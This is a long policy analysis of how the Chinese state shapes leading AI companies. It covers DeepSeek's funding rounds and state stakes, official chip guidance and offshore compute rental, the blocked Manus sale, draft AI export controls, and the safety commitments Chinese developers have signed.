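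Whether a change of venue would help depends on which of the reported fears matters most to officials. If they mainly fear that another government will detain an executive, the companies could meet in China or in a country that both sides trust. If they mainly fear leaks, a different venue won't help much. To verify a pause, outsiders would need to know something about a company's training runs and computing power, and officials may regard that information as secret.

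Travel limits could also help a pause in training hold, because researchers might otherwise take their knowledge to a foreign laboratory that hadn't paused. But the limits wouldn't stop them from joining a Chinese rival outside the deal. Bloomberg's September report also raised the possibility that some engineers would respond by moving abroad earlier in their careers, before their work became sensitive enough for officials to restrict their travel.

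## State money and chip guidance for leading AI companies

Chinese officials try to influence how AI companies get money and computing power. The state's aims can conflict. It wants companies such as DeepSeek to keep up with American rivals, which takes the best available chips, but also to stop depending on American chips.

### How a company becomes a national champion

The state has sometimes appointed its champions directly. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned a field to each of four companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech recognition to iFlytek. It added the face-recognition company SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei. Chinese media called them the "national team". Each company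 was supposed to open a technical platform in its field to smaller firms, and could expect official favour in return.

DeepSeek became a champion differently. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and the leadership took an interest once its models were succeeding. On 17 February 2025, four weeks after the release of R1, Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in Beijing. Jack Ma also attended, a little over four years after regulators stopped Ant's listing. Local officials and state banks could see from the guest list whom the leadership favoured at the time, although attendance brought no published rights or duties.

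In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which is more about using AI than inventing it. The plan calls for AI devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. A company could stop training larger models and still serve this plan, as long as it kept selling its existing ones.

The same week, Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune reported. Zhang wanted each province to build on its own strengths instead of copying the others. Policymakers hoped to avoid a repeat of electric cars, where excess capacity had helped push prices down. Zhang didn't say which part of the AI industry had too much investment, though it was most likely data centres. The government seemed to want to cut waste without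 slowing overall progress. If a company had cancelled a data centre that autumn, it could have looked cautious about AI when it was really following industrial policy.

State investment has grown over the same period. Before 2018, government-linked investors joined fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year. In 2025 they joined more than 140, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026).

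### DeepSeek's funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. According to early reports in May, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip investor known as the Big Fund, was leading DeepSeek's first funding round. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* expected such a deal to bring regulatory protection and state customers, and perhaps pressure over content and over the company's practice of publishing its models. But Liang was the largest backer of the round that closed in June, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

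The round raised about 51 billion yuan, or a little over $7 billion. According to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, commercial investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the online retailer JD.com, got a financial interest in DeepSeek but no votes. They must hold their investment for five years and did not expect board seats. Their money went into a partnership that Liang manages, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund set up in 2025, instead bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up, for a reported 1 billion yuan.

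DeepSeek has never announced the round, but other companies' filings make it possible to check that figure. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gives the valuation this implies:

2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 ≈ 350.9 billion yuan

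At that valuation, 1 billion yuan would buy:

1 billion ÷ 350.9 billion ≈ 0.285 percent

The company register showed the state fund holding about 0.28 percent in July, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A stake of that size would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan, the amount 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The reported 1 billion is therefore rounded up slightly.

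DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks, but Liang suspended it in July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that he was annoyed about leaks of his remarks to investors, among other things. In a transcript that Bloomberg did not verify, Liang spoke of China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. Such remarks would have been awkward for a company the state had just backed, but Fan and Li don't mention any official pressure to stop the round. The round later resumed and raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion.

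The state fund put in roughly another billion. The table gives the shareholdings after 17 November 2026, from 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang, judging by his total stake |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27% | Investors from the second round |
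| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04% | Commercial investors from the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

Liang's direct and indirect stake totals about 67.42 percent, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). He also controls the two investor partnerships through a company that manages both and is 99 percent owned by him, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

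State investors supplied 27 percent of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2 percent of the first, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. They invested about 28.5 billion yuan, equal to 4.6 percent of DeepSeek at the new valuation. These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Only the AI fund's billion came with voting rights.

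DeepSeek evidently had the stronger bargaining position, even with state investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that one of them stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Other investors asked for better terms and found almost nothing negotiable.

### What the state fund can do with 0.39 percent

Under China's Company Law, shareholders in a company like DeepSeek vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles of association provide otherwise. Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, while a merger or a change to the articles needs two-thirds. Under those rules, the fund can neither pass nor block anything. If Liang cancelled a training run, the fund could not outvote him or make him restart it.

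Because the fund is a direct shareholder, the law lets it read DeepSeek's financial reports and board resolutions and ask to inspect its account books. The commercial investors don't have these rights because they are partners in an investment vehicle, not shareholders in DeepSeek. A sharp fall in spending on computing would probably show up in the accounts, so the state might learn of a pause that DeepSeek had not announced.

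State funds can have much more power than their small stakes suggest. For example, the one percent golden share in ByteDance's Chinese business came with a board seat. None of the reports on DeepSeek's funding mentions a board seat or a veto for the AI fund, although a private agreement could contain either. The fund could also sell its shares, since it has no lock-up. They are worth only about 2.4 billion yuan, but a sale by the state's own AI fund would worry other investors.

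DeepSeek's plan to list its shares probably gives officials more influence than the fund's votes do. 刘 cites market reports that DeepSeek would apply at the end of 2026 to join the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The same exchange suspended Ant's listing in 2020. Officials who wanted DeepSeek to delay or hurry a model could raise the matter while its application was pending. A listing would also help foreign observers, because DeepSeek, which now has no routine duty to disclose anything, would have to publish accounts.

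Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "partially state-owned", which is accurate but could give the wrong impression of who controls it. They also say its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. If so, Liang has a good reason to keep officials happy even if they have few votes.

### Official advice on chips

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users). According to one of the newspaper's sources, these problems were the main reason the model missed its planned May release.

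Training is harder than inference on an unfamiliar chip because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, so one fault or slow connection can delay them all. For inference, a company can split the work among small groups of chips that don't depend on each other.

DeepSeek therefore took the officials' advice and dropped the half that didn't work. There is no report that officials punished it, and the state fund bought its shares less than a year later. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder, but that doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

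Officials pushed companies harder over chip purchases. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with export controls. The CAC summoned Nvidia that month over alleged security risks in the chip. In August officials asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. Reuters found in early September that companies still wanted H20s.

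Later that month, according to the *Financial Times*, the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, and they told their suppliers to stop work. Complying may not have been much of a sacrifice, since Reuters had reported the day before that some large companies had little interest in the chip.

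The CAC did not publish a ban on either chip. The companies resisted giving up the H20, which they valued, but quickly gave up the RTX Pro 6000D. This suggests they had some room to resist guidance when following it would hurt them, although the instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D also seems to have been firmer.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China. A data centre operator in Malaysia can buy the chips and rent time on them to a Chinese company. The company's engineers upload their code and training data, run the training remotely and download the finished model. This way, the company doesn't import chips that the United States bans or buy chips that the CAC has told it to avoid.

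The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia in this way. It named DeepSeek as an exception, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips earlier and trained its models in China. Laboratories still relied on offshore chips in July 2026. That month, one practitioner told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were "less than H100", a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. The system it showed in Shanghai the same month links 8,192 of them, which helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of inference.

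DeepSeek has not given up on Nvidia either. The Information reported that it doubled the target for its second funding round partly because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. The party-run Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the round's main priority and mentions a large data centre DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. State investors were helping to fund computing that probably included American chips, a year after officials had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's.

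It can be hard to tell whether a company is renting chips or breaking the export rules. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If the accusation is right, Moonshot took considerable legal risks to avoid slowing down.

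The United States then restricted the renting of computing power as well. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

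That estimate is for the worst case. The United States may grant some licences, and Moonshot may find other suppliers. Chinese companies that want looser controls also have a reason to emphasise the harm, though a company raising money would normally prefer not to tell investors that its next model will be late.

### Why a slower laboratory may not be holding back

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On its usual schedule, its next major model would come out around January 2027, but if losing its overseas chips stretched the gap between releases to a year, the model would not come out until July. Suppose Moonshot had already lost those chips and promised in December 2026 to release no major model before the following June. It would give up nothing by keeping that promise, whereas an American developer that made the same promise might be holding back a finished model.

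DeepSeek's late model in 2025 doesn't qualify as company-level restraint, because DeepSeek was trying to finish it and problems with the chips delayed it. Longer gaps between Moonshot's releases wouldn't qualify either if American export controls caused them, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing could end such a delay by changing its mind. The companies that stopped ordering Nvidia chips made a decision about which supplier to use, not about how capable a model to build.

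A laboratory can be short of chips and still show restraint. It might have enough computing power for two of three projects and drop the one it considers most dangerous. An outsider would need to know how the laboratory used the chips it had. If it kept them all busy training the largest model it could, the shortage is enough to explain its slow progress. If it left usable chips idle or moved them from training to safety testing, it probably held back deliberately, although officials could have told it to. An increase in supply would be a good test, because a laboratory that had only been waiting for chips would start training once they arrived.

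A shortage of computing power may also make laboratories more likely to cut corners on safety, as several people at the Shanghai conference argued to Graylin and colleagues. Chinese developers have an interest in making that argument, since they want the American controls lifted. But safety tests use the same scarce chips as training, so tests that the rules don't require would be easy to cut.

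## Controls on taking AI models and companies abroad

A Chinese AI company can remain within the party-state's reach after it moves abroad. The start-up Manus moved to Singapore in 2025, and Chinese officials still stopped its sale to an American buyer. In October 2026, two ministries proposed rules on taking AI technology out of China. These proposed rules affect how to interpret a company's decision to keep a model to itself.

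### The blocked sale of Manus

Manus became well known in spring 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Meta planned to build Manus's technology into its own products, such as the Meta AI assistant.

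Several Chinese ministries began a joint investigation less than two weeks after news of the deal broke. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was an independent company again. Graylin and colleagues had heard in July that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, but did not confirm this.

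The order's legal basis was therefore investment review, not export control. It names the office but no statute. The office works under the 2020 Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which cover direct or indirect investment in China that gives a foreigner control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. The coverage of indirect investment probably explains how the office could act against a company based in Singapore. If officials prohibit a completed deal, the parties must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

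We know who decided in this case because the office announced its decision. Manus's foreign headquarters and willing buyer did not save the deal. The order concerned who could own Manus and did not require the company to build or abandon any product. It is also a warning to founders who hope to join a pause agreement from abroad without Beijing's consent, since a company that developed its technology in China may still be subject to Chinese orders after it leaves.

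The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, criticised what it called "bathing-style" expansion abroad, in which a company develops technology in China, sets up a shell company in Singapore and sells the result to a large American company. Rong (荣) argues that the Manus case prompted officials to write more general rules. The regulation on outbound investment that took effect in July 2026 governs how companies move people and shares abroad, and the October proposal specifies which technologies the state wants to protect.

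### Which AI technologies the draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and has revised it several times since 2001. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit companies from exporting 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

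The table gives the main AI entries, as 荣 and Xinhua describe them.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; the core technology of very large or very capable models |
| Agents | High-performance agents used mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set marks, such as planning tasks of 20 or more steps |
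| Cyber tools | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of advanced AI chips; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Chinese law reserves the term "core data" for information that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and "important data" is the tier below. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who described "core large models" as prohibited and "important large models" as restricted. These terms refer to a model's training data rather than its capability, so a small model trained on core data would be prohibited, and even the most capable model in China would be only restricted if its developer had used no core data.

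A model counts as very large or very capable if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first test may catch fewer models than the second. A common estimate of training computation multiplies three numbers: six, the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the tokens it trains on. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would therefore reach the threshold after:

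10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 170 trillion tokens of text. Many of the biggest Chinese models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so they can exceed 2 trillion total parameters long before they reach 10²⁶ operations.

By 荣's count, three Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The third test is the least predictable, because a model could drop out of the top ten when a foreign rival releases a better one. Neither 荣 nor the official answers published by Xinhua specify whose ranking would count.

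### Using a model abroad and taking it abroad

Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a restricted Chinese model. It could send questions over the internet to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers without ever holding the model. Or it could pay for a copy to run on its own servers. The bank could then study or modify the model, but someone could also steal it from the bank.

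The draft would require a licence when restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson, whose answers Xinhua published. Access through an API, a website or an app does not count as a technology export, so it would not need a licence. Installing a restricted model on local servers abroad does count, although a Chinese company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. Those do put a copy in foreign hands, so officials presumably consider such small models less sensitive.

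Leaving API access out of the draft makes commercial sense. Graylin and colleagues found that ordinary text services earn little inside China and that a growing share of laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. Restricting API access would have threatened the income that pays for the next generation of Chinese models.

The draft's rules for open-weight models are lenient too, which is more surprising because releasing such a model gives everyone abroad a copy at once. Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry expects to grant almost as soon as companies apply. Technology that is already public would be exempt from the controls. 荣 reads this as exempting the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Pro, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed.

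Openness is also official policy. Xi Jinping promoted open source in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and the commerce ministry describes its automatic licences as support for an open-source ecosystem. Graylin and colleagues, though, thought that laboratories published their models mainly for commercial reasons. The many open releases have served both the policy and the companies' interests, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if the two diverged.

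Once the catalogue takes effect, a developer would need a licence before publishing a new restricted model. An automatic licence should be a formality, but officials would learn of the release in advance from the application and could delay it without announcing a change in policy.

The same distinction would affect outside safety testing. A foreign institute could query a closed model through an API without an export licence, but the developer would probably need a licence to send the institute a copy of the parameters to examine on its own servers. The draft makes joint research that uses overseas resources eligible for automatic licences, which might cover such a test. The ministry also promises extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include no major Western democracy, so the extra help would not benefit an American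 developer trying to check a Chinese one.

### Registration before export

The ministries began requiring registration before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a commerce ministry website before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must also register exports already under way. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

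The Ministry of Commerce requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. The form covers the technology's sender, recipient, destination and purpose, and the value of the export. A future sale like that of Manus could fall under the rule on foreign control, so officials might learn of it before the buyer announced it.

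DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account reported that both companies had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, but did not identify the models or the foreign customers. Its aim was to show that the new rules were harmless, and the English-language reports do not independently confirm its claims.

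Some of those reports make registration sound like permission, including Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the second of which called the result an approval. In its announcement, the ministry asks companies for information but does not describe any decision to approve or refuse an export. Officials could still object informally after reading a form, but two companies completed their registrations within six days, which suggests that officials were not using the process to stop open releases.

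EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download while the draft was pending. The public comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty remains in force and companies don't yet need the new licences.

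### What officials discussed in July

The draft is milder than earlier reports suggested it would be. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, even unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) repeats that account alongside the October proposals. But laboratory leaders denied that same month that they were under any pressure to close their weights.

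The October draft best supports one of the three explanations that Graylin and colleagues considered, that officials had a narrower restriction in mind. The draft leaves API access unrestricted and makes open release easy, but requires a licence for private transfers of restricted technology. If the July talks were about such transfers, a laboratory leader could have known about the talks and still truthfully denied any pressure to close models.

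The timing also fits. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Reuters may have learned of part of that consultation. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had kept changing since the first draft and that the published version included many of the companies' suggestions. Officials may therefore have started with a broader limit on foreign access and dropped it after companies objected, though neither lawyer described such a change.

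It is less likely that the laboratories had not heard, since officials had consulted leading companies, three of which Reuters named. Still, Graylin and colleagues may not have met the executives whom officials consulted. There is no direct evidence on whether agencies disagreed, which is the remaining explanation. Two ministries signed the October draft, but that doesn't show what the CAC or the security services wanted.

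The laboratory leaders also had reasons to reassure the foreigners they were talking to, because their foreign customers would worry about relying on models that Beijing might withdraw. Officials may also have asked them to keep the talks confidential. Even if the leaders were frank, they were describing the situation in July, and the draft doesn't prevent officials from privately asking a company to keep a particular unreleased model in China.

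### What a withheld model would signal

Suppose Alibaba finished its best model yet in spring 2027 and did not publish the weights. It might consider the model dangerous, expect to earn more by keeping it closed, or have received an official instruction.

If the final catalogue resembled the draft, it would be a poor explanation for why Alibaba kept the model closed. Alibaba would need only an automatic licence to publish the model, and the published version would then be outside the controls. If the model stayed closed, Alibaba would need a licence whenever it wanted to install a copy for a foreign customer. Alibaba would have a clear legal reason not to publish only if the model were in a prohibited class, such as models trained on core data.

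Commercial interest would be a better first guess, since Alibaba could keep the weights from competitors and still sell access worldwide through an API without an export licence. Withholding the weights for that reason would still count as company-level restraint, but it would be weak evidence that Alibaba would hold back against its own interests.

Knowing who could use the model would help explain why Alibaba held it back. If both Chinese and foreign customers could buy access, Alibaba would be withholding only the weights, probably for profit but perhaps also because it could not take them back if someone misused them. If only Chinese customers had access, Alibaba would be giving up overseas revenue, which would make an official instruction more likely. Caution would be most plausible if nobody had access, although Alibaba might also be waiting for the CAC to complete the model's filing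 or lack the chips to serve users.

A decision to withhold a model that is very good at hacking would be the hardest to interpret. The draft prohibits the export of AI technology for creating malicious code and restricts the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. According to AsiaOne, the hacking abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A Chinese developer might therefore keep such a model from foreigners to obey the law, but still provide it to Chinese security agencies. A foreign developer that knew only that the model had not been released could mistake this for caution about a dangerous capability.

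Dated safety tests would be better evidence. If Alibaba could show that its staff found a specific danger and decided to withhold the model before officials contacted them, that would suggest the company made the decision itself. The evidence would be stronger if Alibaba named the safeguards it needed before release, then released the model once they worked. As with the passports at DeepSeek, similar moves by unrelated companies at about the same time would point to an official instruction, especially if the companies gave no technical reason. If Alibaba published the weights as soon as it had a better model to sell, a commercial motive would be more likely.

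Licensing records could help too, because they would show whether and when a company had tried to release a model. The commerce ministry collects similar information through registration, but its announcement does not provide for publishing it. Alibaba could show a foreign partner any application it had made, but if there were none, the partner would still not know whether an official had told Alibaba not to apply.

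## The safety commitments Chinese AI companies have signed

A company's earlier promises can help explain why it withheld a model. If it said in 2025 that it would never release a model with a certain dangerous ability, then withheld one in 2026 because tests found that ability, an outsider could reasonably believe it was following its own policy. Chinese companies have signed two sets of safety promises that might help explain such a decision.

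In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only one from China. Two more Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the state. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, along with the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list.

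### What the two texts promise

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| A model over the limit | Follow a process fixed in advance and, in the extreme, don't develop or deploy the model | No specific promise |
| When to test | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before a release or update |
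| What to test | Severe risks, including new kinds of threat | Mainly general abilities and reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| What to publish | A safety framework, and how the company applies it | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and possible risks |
| Open-weight models | No separate promise | Take appropriate safety measures |

Suppose Zhipu trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and no safeguard reliably prevented this. Under the Seoul commitments, Zhipu should already have decided whether such a risk was tolerable. If it wasn't, Zhipu has promised not to release the model or develop it further. DeepSeek signed only the AIIA commitments. If it had trained the same model, it would be committed to testing it, having a process for reducing the risk and telling the public about the danger. It could then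 release the model without clearly breaking any of its promises.

The Chinese wording, like the English translation, contains no threshold. Companies are to set a 安全风险基线, literally "safety risk baseline", that fits their "actual needs". This wording appears in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version of the AIIA text. The first five commitments, including this one, did not change between the two versions, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Neither version specifies what a company must do when a model fails to meet its baseline.

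A baseline normally means a minimum standard, such as a list of security settings required of every product. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research academy that drafted the AIIA commitments, mostly uses the word this way. But *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026) also uses it for an OpenAI policy that, as CAICT describes it, allowed the company to deploy only models of medium risk or lower. A Chinese company could therefore choose to treat its baseline as a stopping point. CAICT's Chinese example in the same passage is Alibaba, whose checks cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

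The Seoul promise to stop also has weaknesses. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. No one can penalise a company that ignores the promise. The text also calls for companies to set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to give those governments details that the companies can't publish. If Zhipu stopped at a threshold, Chinese officials might have helped to choose it.

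The two governments' agencies have also described the Seoul commitments differently. The UK government emphasised in its announcement that companies from China and elsewhere had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. CAICT's summary mentions responsible development and a promise to complete specified tests before release, but omits the promise not to develop or deploy such models.

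### Who convened the Chinese pledge

CAICT drafted and published the December 2024 commitments through the AIIA. It also runs the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that CAICT is a research academy of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. None of these accounts describes an official ordering the companies to sign.

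The companies had reasons to sign even without an order. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer reports that these recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might have signed in 2024 to gain some influence over the next rules, or to avoid looking uncooperative before officials wrote them.

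Two leading developers, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the 17 original signatories or the five companies that joined in 2025. There is no report that officials punished either company, and Moonshot has kept releasing major models. This is some evidence that a company could choose not to sign, but it would be stronger if there were reports that either company had declined an invitation from the AIIA. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists calling for verifiable limits on AI behaviour, so the company's absence from the AIIA list doesn't show that its leaders were indifferent to safety.

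Governments also organized the Seoul commitments, so official involvement alone doesn't make a promise less the company's own. But Britain and South Korea have little power over Zhipu, whereas Chinese agencies decide whether it may offer a chatbot to the public in China. In July 2025 CAICT credited China with actively promoting leading companies' "voluntary" safety commitments. Officials evidently saw no contradiction in promoting voluntary commitments, and the companies may not have either.

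### Whether DeepSeek skipped a second round

CAICT led the release of the revised commitments at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls this a second round and describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from it. If DeepSeek had signed in December and refused in July, that would be a rare case of a leading Chinese developer publicly turning down a state-backed safety initiative.

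The company probably didn't refuse anything, since the revised text names no company as a signatory. The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of research institutions, launched the text in their own name.

The confusion may come from five companies that signed at about the same time: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Zhang and colleagues write that they signed the updated commitments. But DGA Group's *AI Summer Update 2025* (2025), a consultancy's briefing, reports that they signed the original December 2024 text, and Concordia AI describes them as joining the original 17. This matches CAICT's own report, which counts 22 signatories to the original commitments and gives none for the revised text. CAICT had said it would put the revised text into practice with the companies that had already signed. DeepSeek was already one of those companies,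 so it would not appear among the new names.

The 2025 revisions were modest. They added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and expanded the sixth to include assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. In the December 2024 version of the sixth, companies had also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the closest the text came to the risk of humans losing control of AI. The 2025 version drops that phrase and doesn't define the "frontier" risks that companies are meant to prevent.

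### What the companies have done since

Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit, by 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A count in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, found that eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework. These included all three Chinese companies and five from outside China. AI Frontiers likewise found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy".

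In its own November 2025 table of companies, however, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. The institute relied partly on companies' answers to a survey, and Zhipu had answered an earlier one (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Zhipu may have told the institute about a document that the other count left out, either by oversight or because it did not qualify as a framework. A foreign developer would want to read the document, especially its thresholds, before relying on it. MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear to have published frameworks since.

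In the earlier survey, Zhipu also said that its latest flagship model was the same version that had gone through its final safety evaluations. The question is useful because a developer can change a model after testing it, but the only evidence for the answer is Zhipu's own statement.

The AIIA signatories have done more of what they promised, partly because they promised less. CAICT began collecting examples of their safety work in March 2025, and in July it published 43 of them from 18 of the 22 companies. The examples cover safety teams, risk baselines, emergency plans, and ways companies attack their own models to find weaknesses. Forty-three is not many for 18 companies that had each made six commitments. Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail on what each company did. CAICT suggests using outside testing to verify the disclosures in future.

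Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, both of which would matter for a pause deal. DeepSeek did not release the results, so its published record doesn't show whether it found anything worrying.

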